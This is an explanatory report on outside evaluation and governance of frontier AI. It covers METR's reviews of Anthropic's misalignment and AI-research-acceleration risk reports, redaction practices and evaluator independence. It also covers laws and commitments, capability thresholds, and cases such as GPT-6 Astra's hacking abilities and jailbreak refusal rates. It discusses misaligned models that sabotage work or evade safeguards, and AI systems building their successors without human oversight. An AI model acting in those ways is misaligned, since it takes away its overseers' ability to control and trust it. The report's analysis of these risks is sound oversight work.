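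METR published two versions of this review and told readers to rely on the first, which assessed the report as METR originally received it. The second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Reviewing the original report is a good rule in general, because if a company can fix its report before anyone sees the criticism, readers never learn how good the company's reasoning was when it made its decision.

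For the August 2026 report, different METR teams reviewed two sections on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they called relatively lightweight. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

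A low risk that depends on limited capabilities will not last if capabilities keep growing. METR gave Anthropic little credit for the measures that would still have to work on a stronger model, so its agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds.

Jurkovic and colleagues also show how redaction can mislead readers. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic.

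The other team reviewed the section on automated research in November, as part of the acceleration assessment. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, though Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The team had the private report and a lot of other internal data. Brinsa writes that Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in the public version as large but less than a doubling, while its central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

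METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was not false, but it implied that the estimate was safely below two when it could have fallen on either side. Only someone with the private version could have noticed this.

### Can an evaluator criticise a company it depends on?

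METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it refuses any made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses a significant number of free tokens from developers. In the six months to August 2026 it secured funding commitments of about $71 million, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money soon.

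METR needs developers' cooperation. One list has 15 model evaluations that METR published between March 2023 and September 2026, and 12 of them were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. An evaluator that falls out with the developer of a closed model can still test the public version after release, but it loses access to the internal models, the unedited reasoning and the interviews.

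METR acknowledges that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered the silent exit partly to maintain good working relationships, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Each choice is defensible on its own, and a careful author would drop a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. But all of them favour the companies, and readers can't judge their combined effect. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

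METR replies that voluntary pilots develop the methods that formal oversight will need, and that a formal relationship would slow this work down. Events in 2026 give this argument some support. METR now has a reusable questionnaire, a standard way to report redactions and experience testing a company's internal monitoring. Anthropic also gave METR deeper access from August, after METR had sharply criticised it in May, which shows that criticism does not always lead a company to restrict an evaluator's access.

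The reply is less convincing for companies that don't take part. A developer that expects an embarrassing result has little reason to volunteer, and better methods don't change this. Anthropic has been generous by choice and could stop. Governments might also mistake the pilots for oversight and see no hurry to create any, although METR has repeatedly warned against that reading.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, which would reduce the amount of trust involved. Scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator such as METR is not lying, but they could check its judgement on hard questions. They could also tell which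 evaluators were competent, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Competitors could copy good safety practices, which they now struggle to learn about because companies can't easily share such details in private.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The acceleration assessment, which METR published six weeks after her essay, fell far short of this standard. Evaluators can't achieve evidence transparency while the company decides what counts as confidential.

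### What the law and public commitments require

As of December 2026, the European Union's code and the White House accord provide for outsiders to examine a developer's models or practices. The California and New York laws require developers to publish documents and report to officials, but do not give independent evaluators a right of access.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to test models that could pose systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable.

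After release, signatories also have to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they generally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. That is a stronger guarantee than METR had for Sol, since OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions indefinitely. However, it doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

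The AI Act gives the European Commission more power than any evaluator has. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. Developers also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so officials receive some information about models that the public never sees.

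SB 53's rules on redaction are close to METR's approach. A developer may remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the developer redacted honestly. Nobody outside the company has to check beforehand.

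New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's law, but the deadline for reporting serious incidents is 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also adds a state office to oversee developers, but does not give independent evaluators the right to inspect a model.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start without them.

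The companies will also choose their auditors. Anthropic has said that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it assesses and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor that earns much of its income from one developer would fail that test, and even METR's team, working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, only loosely meets the operational requirement. Hiring is the easy part of the pledge to verify, but it doesn't determine how much an auditor can see or publish. An auditor with ten days of interface access and a contract that lets the company block its report would meet the December deadline, as would one with eleven weeks inside the company and the right to describe every redaction.

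## Turning results into a decision

Outsiders can improve the evidence about a model, but the developer still decides how to act on that evidence. Most leading developers have frontier safety policies, which set out in advance how they will decide. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR proposed such policies in 2023, and twelve developers had since published them. The policies centre on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop.

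### What a threshold triggers

The table gives one current threshold from each of three developers. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and, for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A zero-day exploit is an attack method that uses a flaw the defenders don't know about.

| | Anthropic: automated AI research | OpenAI: "Critical" cyber capability | Google DeepMind: research acceleration |
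|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly due in large part to automation | Without human help, the model can find flaws of every severity and build working zero-day exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | AI "has been used to accelerate AI development", and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
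| Main safeguards | Logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats; ambitious security projects; alignment tests; outside review of risk reports | Stronger protection against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, during development and before release | Tighter security for the weights; a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before release or high-risk internal use |
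| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached the threshold | The "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not name |

All three thresholds leave room for judgement. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and Google DeepMind doesn't say how much acceleration is substantial. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework, calls the framework's governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

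Anthropic defines a doubled rate more exactly, as making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. The baseline has to include the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that it will not count the threshold as crossed if AI contributes heavily but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are shrinking. A company in that position could depend on AI for most of its research without crossing Anthropic's threshold or, probably, Google DeepMind's.

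Crossing a threshold used to have a more definite consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay mainly if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show its own models are safe and Anthropic has yet to match them.

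Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. That could well be true, but it means outsiders can no longer predict from a dangerous result what the company will do. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision.

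### Proving danger and ruling it out

A developer can act only once the evidence shows that a model is dangerous (the *rule-in* standard), or act unless the evidence rules the danger out (the *rule-out* standard). The two standards lead to the same decision when a model fails easy tasks or passes very hard ones, but to different ones when the test results are inconclusive, which now happens often.

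Anthropic's policy has leaned towards ruling out dangerous capabilities since October 2024, when it began to require the company to show that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. A 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were already in place.

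The tests then became less useful. A comment quoted in *wunan's shortform* pointed out that, according to an Anthropic system card, all of the company's AI research evaluations were close to their maximum scores. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did part of what crossing the threshold would have required.

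A rule-out standard is safer when tests are poor, but if no test can rule anything out, every new model triggers the safeguards, including harmless ones. The developer then has a reason to make the safeguards cheaper or redefine the threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after that February statement. It cited competition rather than inadequate tests, but the rewrite did make it easier to admit that a threshold might have been crossed.

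### Safety margins and expiry dates

Developers also need a warning before a model reaches a threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to catch models that might reach those levels before their next assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses the risk and plans a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level, the response can include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible when the threshold was set too low, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether a developer changed it for that reason or because it was inconvenient.

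Anthropic's tests were once supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold scale-up. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to show this, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It replaced the numerical margin with informal estimates. Some of the same evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts.

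A margin measured in compute also runs out sooner when progress speeds up. An illustration in Anthropic's current policy assumes that better algorithms and more computing together multiply effective compute by nine each year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, multiplying effective compute by 81 each year, the same margin would last about five months.

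Results therefore need an expiry date. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the information could be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. This helps only if the company notices the increased risk quickly.

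### A threshold at 40 hours

Suppose a developer has promised new safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. Evaluators measure 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8 to 55, and horizons are doubling every four months. (The measurement resembles METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, but the threshold is invented.) The time left before a later model crosses the line is

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / horizon)

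For the best estimate, 40 divided by 16 is 2.5, or 1.32 doublings, which gives 5.3 months.

| Figure used | Horizon now | When it reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 8 hours | In 9.3 months |
| Best estimate | 16 hours | In 5.3 months |
| Upper end | 55 hours | 1.8 months ago |

Under a rule-in standard that uses the best estimate, the developer can release this model without the new safeguards. If the safeguards take four months to build, the developer has to start within about six weeks to have them ready for the model that crosses the threshold. A version of the standard that requires stronger evidence would not call for the safeguards until the lower end of the estimated range reached 40 hours, more than nine months from now. By then the best estimate would be 80 hours.

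Under a rule-out standard, the developer needs the safeguards now, and should have had them almost two months ago. It can't release the model without them unless better evidence brings the upper end of the interval below 40 hours. If it pays for enough long tasks to narrow the interval to between 12 and 22 hours, it can go ahead with the release. That result would expire in about three and a half months, when the upper end for new models would reach 40 hours. Better measurement can therefore give a developer several more months before it needs the safeguards, which is a good reason to pay for it.

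Neither standard accounts for how much harm each mistake would do. If the uncertainty above the best estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true horizon has about a 7% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Acting now would then be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do more than about 14 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, which is probably true for a threshold tied to catastrophe.

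The interval also covers only statistical error. A better scaffold that lengthened the horizon by half, to 24 hours, would cut the best estimate of the time left from 5.3 months to three. If the doubling time fell to two months, whatever time remained would halve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. These organisations could use it to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing.

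No capability threshold appears to have required this. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, and the policy's changelog doesn't mention removing one since April. However, Anthropic had clarified on April 2 that it could pause development or deployment whenever it thought this was appropriate.

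Outsiders had some data on the model's capabilities. In the UK institute's test, the model completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which supported the claim that it was unusually capable. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon came only in May, after the decision.

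An outsider could therefore have agreed that the model was a big step forward, but would have had more trouble showing that a general release was too dangerous. The danger depended on how many serious flaws the model could find in real software and how quickly defenders could repair them, and Anthropic knew much more about the flaws than anyone else did. The decision against a general release was mostly a judgement based on private evidence. It was also temporary, since in June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

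### From "very low" to "low"

In 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its models as very low. Its August 2026 risk report described the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The company's policy doesn't attach a probability to either term, so the change could mean the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The policy also doesn't tie any safeguard to the change in wording.

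Under the policy, a developer should make a strong case that its models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. As long as the risk is only plausible, this case can rest heavily on the limits of what the models can do. When METR reviewed the August report, it agreed with Anthropic mainly because of those limits, so the argument still belonged to this early stage.

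Published numbers contributed very little to this conclusion. METR had access to the internal report and still agreed only as a best guess, so a reader of the public version could not have checked the conclusion. But a company has little to gain by raising its own estimate of the risk, so readers can learn something from the direction of the change, even if not from its size.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

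OpenAI applied a rule-out standard to GPT-6 Astra before it had finished testing the model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of results. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

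By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. That score was weak evidence, since the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

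Expert-led tests provided the most direct evidence. Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results meet much of the threshold, but they cover only one browser and one operating system, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. An outsider could easily have agreed, from the published evidence, with the August statement that Critical capability could not be ruled out, but accepting the September rating required more trust in OpenAI's experts. The UK institute's tests on Zero Energy later supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those tests are relevant to the other route to the threshold, in which a model is given a general goal and attacks hardened targets, though no defenders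 were active. The institute published the results in December, when both models were already on sale.

OpenAI also decided to release Astra, and did so on September 3 after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. At launch, OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as building exploits and planned to let trusted users do more complex work later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

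Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past Astra's refusals. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including software that blocks dangerous exchanges and closer monitoring of risky accounts. But it published neither a failure rate for all the layers together nor a level of remaining risk that would have stopped the release. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether Astra was safe enough to sell, although they could check much of the evidence that it was dangerous.

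### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic changed its account of its own acceleration twice in about two weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026) compared the versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it said this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

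Between the last two filings, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her argument relies on METR's finding that the company's pace had roughly doubled. The policy requires only that automation *plausibly* account for much of the doubling, so METR's tentative attribution to AI is enough to meet that requirement.

The doubling is harder to establish. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends well below and well above two, so it neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. The company would therefore have to act under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", falls between the two, since it lets the company act on a forecast without setting a required level of confidence. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned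 towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July, although METR considered it plausible that it had.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, and it shows that someone outside Anthropic could reach the same verdict from public documents. She still had to trust METR's account of evidence that Anthropic had redacted. Nobody outside the company can properly check its reasoning, because the redacted material included its forecasts for future models. The filing also omits the names of those models and when Anthropic expects the acceleration. Of the four decisions, this one depends most on private forecasts, even though the published numbers were almost enough to support it.

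It is less clear what the company now has to do. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy calls for the logging, security projects and alignment tests in the table above, but not for a pause. A full outside review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, that it does not think this model has crossed it. The company could therefore have met its threshold without having a model that triggers the review.

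Anthropic's policy may also change again. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that, according to the November 2 filing, the company had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible. Anthropic was considering new rules to keep people in control.
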